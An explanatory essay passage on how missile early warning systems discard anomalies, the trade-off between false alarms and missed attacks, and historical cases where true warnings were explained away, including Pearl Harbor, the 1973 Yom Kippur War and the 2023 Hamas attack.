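# Discarding anomalies and recognizing new kinds of attack in missile early warning

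## How missile warning decides what to report and what to discard

Missile early warning systems use satellites and radars to detect missile launches and nuclear explosions and alert governments and commanders while they can still act. The sensors also pick up sunlight, auroras, wildfires, satellites and their own faults, which vastly outnumber attacks. Reporting all of these would overwhelm decision-makers, and a single false report of a nuclear attack, if believed, could start a war. Engineers therefore design warning systems to recognize missiles by their known appearance, and operators discard most signals that do not match, which may include those from a new kind of weapon.

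### From hot exhaust to a report

The public knows the American procedures mainly through a few released documents. The fullest is SI 534-16, a 111-page instruction that US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, issued in September 2011 and released with redactions in 2018. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) quotes it at length and comments on it. Newer orders may have replaced the instruction, and some of the equipment has certainly changed.

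An infrared satellite is the first to detect a long-range missile rising from its silo, by the heat of its exhaust. AU Space Primer's *Missile Warning Systems* (2003), a US Air University textbook chapter, explains how this worked on the Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites, first launched in 1970. A telescope focused the heat on an array of more than 6,000 detector cells, and the satellite turned once every ten seconds so that the array swept the face of the Earth. A cell passing over a hot source produced a signal proportional to the source's intensity, which the satellite digitized and sent to the ground. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired the last two DSP satellites in September 2026. Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), also detects heat, and operators can point some of its sensors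 at chosen areas.

Software on the ground extracts the data relevant to launches and nuclear explosions from this stream. A crew at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado checks the result and "types" the event, or assigns it to a class of missile. If two satellites view the plume from different angles, the crew can also determine its position in three dimensions.

Some minutes later, the missile climbs into the view of a ground radar. The United States and its allies keep such radars in Massachusetts, California, Alaska, North Dakota, Greenland and northern England. The older Cape Cod model could detect an object the size of a small car from up to about 3,000 nautical miles away. When the radar's computer attributes successive detections to one moving object, it links them into a track. Because these radars also follow thousands of satellites and pieces of debris, the computer must determine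 whether the object's path comes down or continues around the Earth.

Both streams go to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defense command. Its staff correlate them, and its commander tells the two governments whether North America is under attack. Warning staffs confirm an attack with two physically different kinds of sensor, usually infrared and radar, a practice they call dual phenomenology. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a Space Force directive, explains that this is necessary because the infrared satellites cannot give unambiguous strategic warning by themselves.

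SI 534-16 divides this work into three roles. Detection means picking out a "mission event", such as a launch, from the known satellite population and from noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means separating events that threaten US interests from those that do not, using features such as location and direction of flight. Notification means sending the results to command centers. The instruction ties the ability to perform each role to a rate of anomalous reports. Staff can adjust this relationship, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated." Noise or a satellite that resembles a launch closely enough may produce a launch report.

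### A vocabulary for things that do not fit

In that passage, "anomalous" means roughly "mistaken." To study new weapons, we need a wider sense of the word and separate words for the possible causes of an anomaly. A coin-operated parking meter provides an everyday example of each cause.

| Term | Meaning | At the parking meter |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | A detection that does not fit the patterns a system or analyst expects, whatever its cause | A disc whose weight matches no coin on the meter's list |
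| Noise | Detections that come from sensor faults, nature or irrelevant activity | A button, or a knock that jolts the scale |
| Novelty | A real object or event of a kind that nobody has seen or modelled before | A genuine coin of a denomination that did not exist last week |
| Rejection rule | A rule that removes a detection from further processing because it does not fit | The meter drops every unlisted disc into the return tray |
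| Abstention | A classifier's option to give no answer and pass the case on | The meter holds the disc for an attendant to look at |
| Base rate | How common the thing sought is among all the detections examined | One coin in 10,000 is counterfeit |
| Covariate shift | A change in the data in which known kinds of object look different | Old coins wear thin and weigh less |
| Semantic shift | A change in the data in which a new kind of object appears | The mint issues the new denomination |

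The worn coins and the new denomination are both examples of distribution shift, which is any change between the data engineers used to build a system and the data it now receives. They need different fixes, because widening the weight tolerance lets the worn coins through but leaves the meter without a value for the new denomination.

Rejection rules are attractive because when real attacks are very rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a meter for testing coins catches every counterfeit and wrongly flags one good coin in a hundred. If one coin in 10,000 is counterfeit, the meter flags that coin and about 100 good ones, so some 99 percent of its alarms are false. Nuclear missile attacks on the United States are rarer still, since none has ever happened. Missile launches, however, are common. Hayes reports six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley,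 and hundreds in a day during recent wars. In the figures Hayes reproduces from the late 1970s and early 1980s, only six events were escalated to a threat assessment conference. No comparable current data are public, so outsiders cannot tell how many events the system now detects and dismisses each day.

### Why fewer false alarms mean more misses

A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not happening, and a miss is a failure to report one that is. Turner (1969) observed in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures* that near-certain detection and a very small chance of false alarm "work against each other," and showed why with a deliberately simple model and hypothetical numbers. Turner worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center serving the US military.

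In the model a computer counts apparent launches over the past five minutes and issues a warning when the count reaches a threshold N. An attacker fires 20 missiles within that time, and the sensor detects each one independently with probability p. The chance of a warning is then the chance of at least N detections:

P(warning) = Σ C(20, n) pⁿ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ⁿ, summed from n = N to 20

Meanwhile nature produces false detections at random, at an average rate R. A false warning happens when a false detection arrives just after exactly N − 1 others have accumulated within the window T, so that

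false-warning rate = R × (RT)ᴺ⁻¹ ÷ (N − 1)! × e⁻ᴿᵀ

Using p = 0.7 and a threshold of 11, Turner found that about 20.6 false detections an hour would yield two false warnings a year. The other rows below apply the two formulas to the same sensor with different thresholds.

| Threshold | Chance of missing a 20-missile attack | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | about 280 a year |
| 11 | 5% | 2 a year |
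| 14 | 39% | one in about 170 years |

Harmless and hostile events can produce similar sensor readings, so raising the threshold reduces false warnings but misses more real attacks, and lowering it does the reverse. A better sensor can reduce false warnings without changing the chance of catching a real attack. If engineers halve the false detections from 20 an hour to 10 and leave the threshold at 11, false warnings fall from 1.5 a year to about one in 600 years. Turner also pointed out that when the threshold is high, an attacker knows how many missiles they can launch without triggering a warning. They can launch ten if the threshold is 11, and eighteen if it is 19.

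These figures assume that the system recognizes the attacker's missiles as reliably as the ones it was designed to detect. If a new weapon looked odd enough to cut p from 0.7 to 0.4, the chance of a warning at the threshold of 11 would drop from 95 percent to about 13 percent. The record of false alarms would not show the change, because the harmless background would stay the same.

Dual phenomenology eases the trade-off by adding independent evidence. Turner's example has three independent systems, each with a 95 percent chance of warning of an attack and two false warnings a year. If any one of them suffices, the combination almost never misses an attack, but it gives a false warning every two months. If two must agree, the chance of a warning is still 99 percent, and a false one comes about once in 4,200 years. If all three must agree, the chance of a warning falls to 86 percent. Requiring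 agreement can also shorten the warning, since a system that gives 20 minutes' notice may have to wait for one that gives 10, leaving the commander with 10 minutes.

The large gain depends on the systems making errors independently, and Turner doubted that real systems would, since one natural event can fool several sensors at once. Within a single system, if the same total number of false detections arrived in pairs, false warnings would rise from two a year to 149. Corroboration can also fail for unfamiliar objects. To match a radar detection with an earlier infrared one, the computer uses the rocket's early flight to predict where the object should be later, and accepts a match only within a region around that point, called a gate. A vehicle that turns after its rocket burns out may leave the gate. Turner's scheme labels an event "unverified" if the second system should have detected it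 but apparently did not, and stricter matching produces more of these events. A real weapon whose path prevents a match can therefore get the same label as a false detection by the first sensor. Turner labeled events outside the area that both systems watch "unverifiable", and treated them as reports from one system alone.

### Two standards of warning

The right reporting threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake, and US Strategic Command treats strategic and theater warning differently. Strategic warning concerns attack on the homeland. SI 534-16 requires it to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous because "there is little room for error." Theater warning concerns regional missiles fired at forces and allies abroad. These missiles arrive within minutes, so theater commanders want the fastest possible report. They have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning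 and accept "the increased likelihood of false event reports."

The difference makes sense given what the recipients do next. A fact sheet from U.S. Strategic Command, archived in 2012, mentions evacuating buildings and intercepting the missile. A needless trip to the shelter does little harm, and the crew can retract the alarm. An earlier directive from the command, *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), contains a script for this, in which the crew that sent a bad report says "cancel" three times over the voice circuit. Even so, in peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a theater missile message. In a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one, which speeds up reporting but gives less protection against accidental reports.

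The instruction also defines types of error in theater reporting. A false report is one that did not meet the release criteria or whose event did not occur. A mission failure occurs when a missile event meets the criteria but no operator releases a report of it. Event mistyping puts a real event in the wrong class, for example by reporting a theater missile under the separate heading of combined early warning. Mistyping matters because the event type triggers particular actions at the operational and strategic levels. A double release reports one missile under two track numbers, so that it looks like two missiles.

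Unlike ordinary false alarms and misses, false reports and mission failures are defined partly by the release criteria, which makes the terms hard to apply to new kinds of attack. Under the 2004 directive, a false report had to fail the criteria and describe something that did not happen. In 2011 the "and" became an "or". Read literally, this meant that an operator who reported a real missile of an unlisted kind would have made a false report. An operator who withheld the report would have avoided the main definition of mission failure, although the next sentence counts any missed missile event as one. This may be loose drafting, and the criteria may be broad enough to cover most surprises, but Strategic Command withheld the 2004 table from the public copy. According to the 2004 directive, staff derived its definitions from operational launches, as general guidelines for judging whether an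 event is valid, so weapons that had never been launched contributed nothing to them.

Hayes goes further than the instruction in several places. Hayes infers that a theater error might spread into the strategic system within minutes, because the same satellites and control station feed both theater and strategic channels. The shared equipment is on record and the inference is plausible, but Hayes cites no case of an error spreading this way. Hayes also considers it "dubious" that a system centered on ballistic missiles can warn of cruise missiles and drones, and thinks the constant demand for unambiguous information is unrealistic. A smaller guess, that "walkers" are officers who carry information between consoles, looks weak because the 2004 directive mentions "Slow Walker" alongside infrared reports of fires and explosions, which suggests a kind of heat source.

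### Four places to lose a new weapon

Warning of a new weapon can fail in four ways: no sensor detects the weapon, a filter removes its signal, an analyst explains the signal away, or the people who recognize the weapon do not act.

Sensors miss things because of limited coverage as well as limited sensitivity. Under SI 534-16, a sensor system counts as "green" when it covers at least 75 percent of the threat area, so a green system can leave up to a quarter of it uncovered. Adversaries also design weapons to exploit these gaps. Stone (2022), in *Orbital Vigilance*, argued that China and Russia had built long-range missiles, including low-flying cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons faster than Mach 5, to evade SBIRS and older American sensors. Stone was making a case for buying more satellites, but Turner had already suggested in 1969 that a good warning system might lead an enemy to invent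 weapons that get around it.

Filtering is harder to notice from outside because it discards detections the sensor has already made. Turner allowed for a screening step that removes detections "whose descriptions do not correspond to known threat classes" before the computer counts them. His own list of threat classes included the fractional orbital bombardment system, a weapon placed in low orbit and brought down on its target, usually before one full orbit. Such a weapon could pass the screen once it was on the list, but before that it could have looked like another satellite. Turner conceded that new threat classes might not be immediately identifiable as threats, and wanted flexible systems, with people to handle what the designers had not foreseen. The Space Force now gives part of that job to the 11th Space Warning Squadron, which Space Operations Command assigns to try experimental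 methods against emerging missile threats. Some detections that are not missiles are also recorded under other headings, since the 2004 directive provides for messages on infrared "special events" such as fires and explosions.

Explaining away happens after the data reach a person. In theater warning, the Missile Warning Center gathers reports from different ground stations and summarizes events for commanders. In its summaries, it may discount information it judges invalid. Without that power, it would have to pass on every glitch. But its staff base this judgment on what they already believe is likely, and better sensors don't correct those beliefs.

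Even a correct identification may not lead to action. SI 534-16 tells crews to expect silence from some recipients on the voice circuit, particularly during real events, when those recipients may have more urgent work. Turner thought some attacks might hide their origin so well that nobody could confidently name the attacker. That might rule out retaliation and leave defense as the only option, however well the sensors had worked.

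## Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Yom Kippur War in 1973: true signals explained away

Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur. In both cases the defenders detected real preparations or approaching forces, and the reports reached people who could have responded but who found harmless explanations for them. Neither case involved modern missile warning, but official inquiries questioned the participants in unusual detail, so the evidence can be traced to the moment when someone dismissed it.

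### The radar contact at Opana

The US Army had placed a mobile radar at Opana, on the northern tip of the island of Oahu, about two weeks before the attack. Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott operated it that Sunday. They reported to an information center at Fort Shafter, where the only officer on duty was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot working his second shift there. Tyler spoke first, in the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army*. Lockard followed in 1944, in the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard, Signal Corps, United States Army*, and Elliott after the war, in the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack's *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr*. Together they give this sequence:

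| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00 | Lockard and Elliott start the radar. Tyler reports to the center. |
| 7:00 | The scheduled session ends and the center's plotters go to breakfast. The truck for Lockard and Elliott has not come, so they keep the set running for practice. |
| 7:02 | An echo appears 136 miles away, about 3 degrees east of north. |
| 7:02 to about 7:10 | Lockard checks the set for a fault. Elliott plots the contact and urges him to report it. |
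| About 7:10 | Elliott finds nobody on the direct line to the center. He tries the administrative line and reaches the switchboard operator. |
| 7:15 to 7:20 | Tyler talks to Lockard and tells him not to worry about it. |
| Before 7:45 | The radar loses the aircraft some 20 miles out, among echoes from the mountains. |
| 7:55 | The attack begins. |

Lockard first thought the equipment had failed. The echo was the largest he had ever seen, so strong that it resembled the main pulse, the mark a radar's own transmission leaves on the screen. He adjusted the set, found nothing wrong and decided he was looking at a flight of some sort.

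The two privates disagree about how quickly they reported the echo. Lockard said they phoned when the aircraft had closed to 132 miles, four miles nearer than at the first echo. Elliott estimated that seven or eight minutes passed before the call, partly because Lockard thought their work had ended at seven and did not want to report the reading. The aircraft flew about 116 miles between the first echo and the last in at most 43 minutes. At that speed, they would have covered the four miles in about a minute and a half, and by Elliott's estimate the aircraft were within about 115 miles when he phoned. Tyler said the call came at about 7:20, which fits Elliott's version better.

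Tyler had a reason to expect friendly aircraft. According to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*, a friend in the bomber force had told him that a local radio station played Hawaiian music without interruption when bombers were flying in from the mainland, so that they could home in on the signal. Tyler heard this music on his drive to work and correctly inferred that bombers were coming, as about a dozen B-17s were on their way. *'Pearl Harbor' Man OK With Decision* (Dunford, 1999) reports that he still defended his judgment 58 years later. When the commission's chairman suggested that a Navy task force might have been nearby, Tyler replied only that the Navy usually kept its movements secret and that he did not know what it was doing.

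The B-17s accounted for the presence of aircraft north of Oahu, but not for the size of the echo. Lockard testified that he told Tyler it looked like an unusually large number of planes, and Tyler remembered hearing of "a large number of aircraft." A dozen bombers might be called a large number over the telephone, but the first Japanese wave had more than 180 aircraft.

The contact's direction also fit poorly with a flight from San Francisco, which would have approached Oahu from the northeast, roughly 50 degrees away from the bearing Elliott gave. The National WWII Museum, however, puts the contact almost on the line from San Francisco. Tyler told the Roberts Commission he had thought the planes were off course and perhaps "working out some problem." If he thought this at the time, he had added a second assumption to keep the first one.

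Tyler had no good way to check. No controller was on duty, the Navy had not yet sent liaison officers to the center, and he had seen the plotting board in use only once before. Later boards of inquiry did not find him negligent. It is also unclear what response he could have started. Frank Knox, the secretary of the Navy, visited Hawaii within days and wrote in the Navy Department's *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President* that proper handling of the contact would have prevented most of the damage. That seems optimistic, since Knox also recorded that the Army had no fighters warmed up and no crews at its antiaircraft batteries. Still, 35 minutes of warning would have given the ships time to man the rest of their guns.

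After the raid, the Army's radars plotted the Japanese aircraft flying back north toward their carriers, but again the information did not reach the right people in time. According to Knox, the Navy searched to the south and did not receive the plot until Tuesday, two days later. Tyler explained that he had been confused and had not thought to pass the plots on.

### A submarine at the harbor entrance

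An hour before the first bombs fell, the destroyer *Ward* sank a small submarine off the harbor entrance. The destroyer's captain, William Outerbridge, radioed that his ship had "attacked, fired upon, and dropped depth charges on a submarine" in the defensive sea area. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Ward, Report of Pearl Harbor Attack* times the message at 6:45, while the Honolulu Star-Advertiser gives 6:53. The watch officer ashore had received it by 7:12.

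The Navy expected submarines more than any other danger, so officers could take this report seriously without imagining a new kind of attack. But ships had already reported many submarine contacts, and nothing had come of them. Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district, wondered whether this was the start of hostilities but, as Knox recounts, dismissed the thought because of those earlier contacts. The Navy sent another destroyer to investigate, and officers telephoned one another until the aircraft arrived.

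Bloch compared the message with the wrong set of earlier reports. The many false alarms from doubtful sounds on listening devices were little reason to doubt a gun crew that had fired at a visible conning tower. Outerbridge's crew had also seen something odd, which their action report describes as a tube about 80 feet long with a small oval conning tower and no deck. It was a two-man midget submarine, carried to Hawaii by a larger one, but in their radio message they called it simply "a submarine." Some people doubted the *Ward*'s marksmanship for decades, until a University of Hawaii team found the wreck in 2002 with a shell hole at the base of the conning tower, as the Naval History and Heritage Command reports.

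By 7:20 the Navy ashore had word of a submarine and the Army had word of a large flight of aircraft. These were independent observations by different means, as dual phenomenology now requires, but no one in Hawaii had both. The radar echo could be explained as a flight of B-17s and the submarine report as the mistake of a jumpy destroyer captain, but neither explanation accounted for both reports. Seeing the reports together would have made these explanations harder to believe, though it would not have proved that an attack was coming.

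### Torpedoes in 45 feet of water

The attack's new element was a torpedo that aircraft could drop into a shallow harbor. An ordinary aerial torpedo plunges before climbing to its running depth, so in shallow water it hits the bottom. Japan's torpedoes went down about 150 feet in the open sea, according to the Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum, but Pearl Harbor was only some 40 to 45 feet deep.

American officers had considered the risk of a torpedo attack on Pearl Harbor. In November 1940 British aircraft torpedoed Italian battleships at anchor in Taranto, and Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, wrote that the raid had increased his concern for the fleet. The Navy Court of Inquiry (1946) cites a letter of 24 January 1941 in which the secretary of the Navy listed six dangers to Pearl Harbor in order of importance and probability, with air bombing first and air torpedo attack second.

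Three weeks later, Stark gave a reason to worry less about torpedo planes. In the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations' *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks, Pearl Harbor* (1941), he told Admiral Husband Kimmel, the Pacific Fleet's new commander, that one could assume a successful drop needed at least 75 feet of water, and that 150 feet was desirable. The Taranto torpedoes had been dropped in 84 to 90 feet of water. Stark concluded that shallow water limited the need for nets, which were also heavy, expensive and likely to obstruct ships. Bloch replied in March that the harbor was 45 feet deep and, partly for this reason, recommended against nets. Kimmel agreed, at least until someone developed a lighter kind, as the congressional report *Pearl Harbor Attack* recounts.

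Stark's letter contained a clue that its own rule was wrong. As an extreme case of protection, he described the double nets that the French had hung around the battleship *Richelieu* at Dakar, and remarked that the water there was very shallow. He did not mention that British aircraft had torpedoed the ship there in July 1940, in water charted at seven fathoms (42 feet).

On 13 June 1941 Stark's office withdrew the rule, but ambiguously. Rear Admiral Royal Ingersoll wrote to the naval districts, with a copy to Kimmel, in the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations' *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks* (1941). He reported that American and British torpedoes had recently made good runs after dives of considerably less than 75 feet, so no depth could "arbitrarily be assumed as providing safety." But in the same paragraph he called an attack in 60 feet or more "much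 more likely." A reader in Honolulu could take the letter as a warning that the old limit no longer held, or as reassurance that a 45-foot harbor was still an unlikely target. The fleet did not install nets.

Japan solved the problem by fitting fins that kept the torpedo from diving too steeply. Its aircraft also let out a wire from a drum as the torpedo fell, and the drag held the nose up. Torpedoes did most of the damage to the fleet. Yet Knox, who noted the large vanes on their tails and understood their purpose, told the president that the attack "has not disclosed any new or potent weapons." He was looking at the parts, which were mostly old, but their combination was new in a way that mattered to planners because it removed the Navy's reason for ruling out an attack.

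Distance and American naval strength did more than the shallow-water rule to make the raid seem improbable. The rule did not make Tyler misread the radar, and the Japanese could have attacked with bombs alone, the danger the Navy had ranked first. Officers had recorded the danger of an air raid but stopped expecting one. *Critical Period*, a chapter of the Army board's report, contrasts two statements by General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff. In February 1941 he counted a surprise air raid among "the real perils of the situation" in Hawaii. In 1944 he testified that, as far as he recalled, Washington had not anticipated an attack there.

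### Signals, noise and hindsight

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the standard account of how true signals are explained away in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She defines a signal as a piece of evidence that points to a particular danger or enemy intention, and noise as the mass of irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. American intelligence was reading Japan's diplomatic code and had plenty of information. Wohlstetter argued that analysts failed because too much of it pointed elsewhere, and because people tend to pick out the signals that fit what they already expect.

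Her term "noise" covers much more than the glare and faulty circuits that trouble a satellite. It also includes true reports about other matters. In early December, naval intelligence saw Japanese ships and transports moving toward Southeast Asia and correctly inferred that an offensive was coming there. Japan struck Malaya, Hong Kong and the Philippines within the same 24 hours as Pearl Harbor. Those reports were signals to an officer defending Manila but noise to one defending Hawaii, so nobody could have sorted them before knowing which question to ask.

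In his foreword to the book, the economist Thomas Schelling attributed the disaster to "a poverty of expectations." SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces his longer list of ingredients, including procrastination, internal disagreement, bad luck and "some measure of genuine novelty introduced by the enemy." The evidence from Hawaii supports treating novelty as one factor among many.

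One objection is that a signal is recognizable only in hindsight. Wohlstetter herself noted that after an attack everyone can see which reports mattered, and that investigators pull those from the files and leave thousands of others behind. To judge whether Bloch should have acted, we would need to know how many earlier submarine reports looked as good as the *Ward*'s. Knox mentioned "quite a number" of them but didn't describe any. The objection has less force at Opana. Lockard noticed that the echo was exceptional while he was watching it, and Elliott was pleased enough with the long-range reading to take the log back to camp to show it off.

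David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, objected in 1991 that Japan had not told its own diplomats about the raid, so the intercepted messages contained no signal of an attack on Pearl Harbor. If Kahn is right, the main failure in Washington was a lack of data, and sharper analysis would not have fixed it. His argument does not apply to the radar contact or the *Ward*'s report, which were specific and true but came very late. Wohlstetter's account describes the months before the attack better than the last hour, when there were two good observations and very little noise.

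### The Israeli "concept"

Thirty-two years later, the Israeli army's Military Intelligence directorate had far more evidence than Tyler and far longer to think about it. It also had a theory of when Egypt would fight, which Israelis came to call "the concept." The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry under Supreme Court president Shimon Agranat, set it out in 1974 as two premises:

1. Egypt will not go to war until it can strike deep inside Israel from the air, and above all hit the main air bases, so as to paralyze the Israeli air force.
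2. Syria will not launch a major attack unless Egypt attacks at the same time.

By this reasoning, there would be no war on either front without the aircraft. An error in it was dangerous because of another belief the commission identified, that Military Intelligence could give enough warning of an attack to mobilize the reserves. Its head, Major General Eli Zeira, had assured the army of this. Reservists made up most of Israel's army, and its plans assumed at least 48 hours' notice.

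The first premise came from good intelligence. Egyptian leaders had held this view after their air force was destroyed in 1967, and Israel learned of it from secret Egyptian material, much of it supplied by Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late president Gamal Abdel Nasser. For a while the premise also predicted events correctly, as President Anwar Sadat repeatedly threatened war without starting one.

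In October 1972 Sadat changed his mind and told his generals to prepare a limited war with the weapons they had. The army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip on the far bank, under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side. Egypt did not need to defeat the Israeli air force, only to keep it away from the crossing. The concept gave a sound condition for one kind of war, but Egypt was now preparing a different kind. In classifier terms, this was semantic shift, because a new class had appeared that the old test for war could not detect. Reports of the change reached Israel, but Military Intelligence did not revise the premise.

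### The alert of spring 1973

The concept seemed to pass a decisive test that spring. Marwan and other sources warned of an attack in May, and Egypt moved forces toward the canal. Zeira judged war unlikely. Lieutenant General David Elazar, the chief of staff, was less sure and ordered an alert called Blue-White, which lasted until August. The army called up some reservists, brought forward the formation of new units and spent tens of millions of Israeli pounds, but no attack came.

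When no war came in May, Zeira gained authority and Elazar lost some, but this was weak evidence that Egypt was still waiting for aircraft, as the concept held. Sadat may have intended to attack that month and then postponed it, as some historians believe. If so, the warnings were right when the sources gave them. Sadat himself later claimed instead that he had never meant to fight in May and had wanted Israel to exhaust itself with mobilizations.

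The alert also helped, since the new units and improved fortifications were in place in October. It is hard to say how much it dulled later responses, because Israeli leaders had other reasons to avoid mobilizing, including the fear that a call-up would provoke Egypt and Syria. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, recommends basing military plans on an adversary's posture and readiness for war, without waiting for certainty. Blue-White shows how demanding that advice can be to follow, since an adversary can hold a threatening posture for months or adopt it every year.

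### Fitting the evidence to the concept

From mid-September, reports accumulated quickly. Military Intelligence accepted nearly all of them as accurate and gave each an explanation that left the concept intact.

| What Israel observed | How Military Intelligence explained it |
|---|---|
| Syria massed forces opposite the Golan Heights in September. | Syria feared an Israeli attack after losing a dozen aircraft in an air battle on 13 September. |
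| On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the Syrian army was in position to attack. | Syria would not fight without Egypt. |
| From 1 October Egypt moved troops, guns and bridging equipment to the canal. | Egypt was holding a large exercise, as it had announced. |
| Photographs taken on 4 October showed a deployment on the canal larger than any Israel had seen before. | The exercise accounted for it, together with Egyptian fear of an Israeli strike. |
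| On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. | Analysts had no settled explanation. They considered a quarrel between the Soviets and their allies. |

On 1 October, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Southern Command, wrote that the Egyptian exercise might be camouflage for an attack. Two days later he listed details that did not fit an exercise. His superior left the assessment out of the command's report, and Zeira learned of it only after the war.

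On 5 October Military Intelligence issued a bulletin that described the Egyptian deployment at length and conceded that it showed signs of an offensive. Military Intelligence still considered the probability of war low because, to the best of its judgment, Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces. It based that conclusion on a belief about Egyptian thinking formed years earlier, not on the deployment it had observed.

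Warning signs are easier to explain away when analysts judge reports one at a time. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of war at 1 percent and receives five reports, each twice as likely if war is coming as if it is not. One report raises the chance to 2 percent, which hardly seems enough to alert a minister. All five multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and raise the chance to 24 percent. These numbers are invented, and the multiplication holds only if the reports are independent. In 1973 some were not. An exercise would produce troop movements, ammunition convoys and heavy radio traffic all at once, so an analyst should count them as something closer to one report. The Soviet evacuation was stronger evidence of war because an Egyptian exercise gave the Soviets no reason to send families home.

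The evacuation did cause alarm. On 5 October Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert and sent more tanks to the Golan, but he did not mobilize the reserves. That night Marwan met the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London and told him that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. His message reached Israeli leaders before dawn. They expected the attack at sunset, but it began at about two in the afternoon. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

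### What historians dispute about 1973

The Agranat Commission blamed the intelligence failure on "doctrinaire" attachment to the concept. It recommended removing Zeira, several of his subordinates, and Elazar, but cleared Meir and Defense Minister Moshe Dayan of direct responsibility. Many Israelis found this division of blame unjust, and Meir resigned within days of the interim report. The commission's full report and testimony stayed secret for decades. As archives opened, historians challenged the commission's account.

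Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist, puts more weight on individuals. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), he argued that many officers in Military Intelligence doubted the concept by October, and that Zeira and his chief Egypt analyst closed off the debate. He also accuses Zeira of misleading his superiors about secret listening devices in Egypt. By Bar-Joseph's account, Dayan and Elazar were partly reassured because they believed the devices were on and had picked up nothing alarming, when Zeira had kept them switched off for fear of exposing them. Zeira has disputed this.

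The historian Yigal Kipnis, working from Israeli and American records, focuses on Israel's political leaders. His *1973: The Road to War* (2013) describes secret Egyptian peace overtures in 1973 and argues that Meir and Dayan knew a diplomatic deadlock could lead to war. On this reading, they tolerated the risk because they were confident of winning, and a better estimate from Zeira might have changed less than the commission supposed.

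Zeira has offered a third account, in which Marwan was a double agent who fed Israel the concept and then warned it too late. The Mossad's former chiefs and Bar-Joseph reject this account, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that Marwan's last warning was substantially true. The archival work does not overturn the commission's description of the concept, but it suggests that the concept needed people to defend it, and that in 1973 a few people in senior posts could keep the doubts of many others from reaching the cabinet.

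### One contact, many reports and the attack of 2023

Tyler quickly improvised his explanation from a radio program and a friend's remark. He had no theory to defend, and ordinary procedures could have corrected him, such as keeping a list of expected flights, having a Navy officer in the room or requiring the center to identify every large contact. Military Intelligence had experts, secret sources and a theory that had succeeded before. More reports of the same kind would not have helped, because analysts could attribute any number of them to the exercise. They needed to decide in advance what observation would count against the theory, and to look for evidence about its premise, such as whether Sadat still thought he needed the aircraft.

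Hamas's attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, had features of both cases. The Israeli army published the main findings of its own inquiries in February 2025. Its investigators found that intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and preferred economic relief to a large war. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault, known as "Jericho Wall," but officers treated it as an aspiration. Their mistake resembled the 75-foot rule more than the concept, because they dismissed a known form of attack that they thought the enemy could not carry out. The army had prepared for raids by dozens of fighters at a few points on the border, but according to the investigators, more than 5,000 people crossed it.

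On the night before the attack, Hamas operatives also activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards in their phones. This was a weak, ambiguous signal because they had done the same before without attacking. Senior officers discussed it and other signs in the early hours, thought an exercise or a limited action more likely than a major attack, and made only small changes to the border's defenses. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, reported in March 2025 that it too had failed to turn the captured plan into a scenario to prepare for. It also blamed government policy toward Gaza, a criticism that people close to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu rejected.

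In November 2025 an expert committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's inquiries and judged several of them inadequate. It concluded that Israel had held exceptionally good intelligence that could have led to a warning, and it wanted a fuller investigation of how the army had handled Jericho Wall. In most of these inquiries the security services were investigating themselves, and the army's left out the cabinet's decisions, so they cannot settle how much of the failure lay in intelligence. Israeli officers already knew the danger of a fixed theory. After 1973, Military Intelligence had created a section to argue against the prevailing assessment, and it was still operating in October 2023.

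## The 1960 moonrise, the 1979 Vela flash and the 1983 Soviet alarm: why rejection rules exist

Most strange detections in missile warning are harmless, though the officers who dismissed true reports in 1941 and 1973 look careless in hindsight. The case for rejecting anomalies rests on the false alarms of the Cold War, when a mistaken report could have reached a national leader within minutes.

### The moon rises over Thule

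The US Air Force revived plans for the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of three northern radar stations, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command study, the November 1957 requirement already called for radars that would "reject false alarms precipitated by meteors and atmospheric phenomena." Ray's summary of the requirement doesn't mention the moon or satellites.

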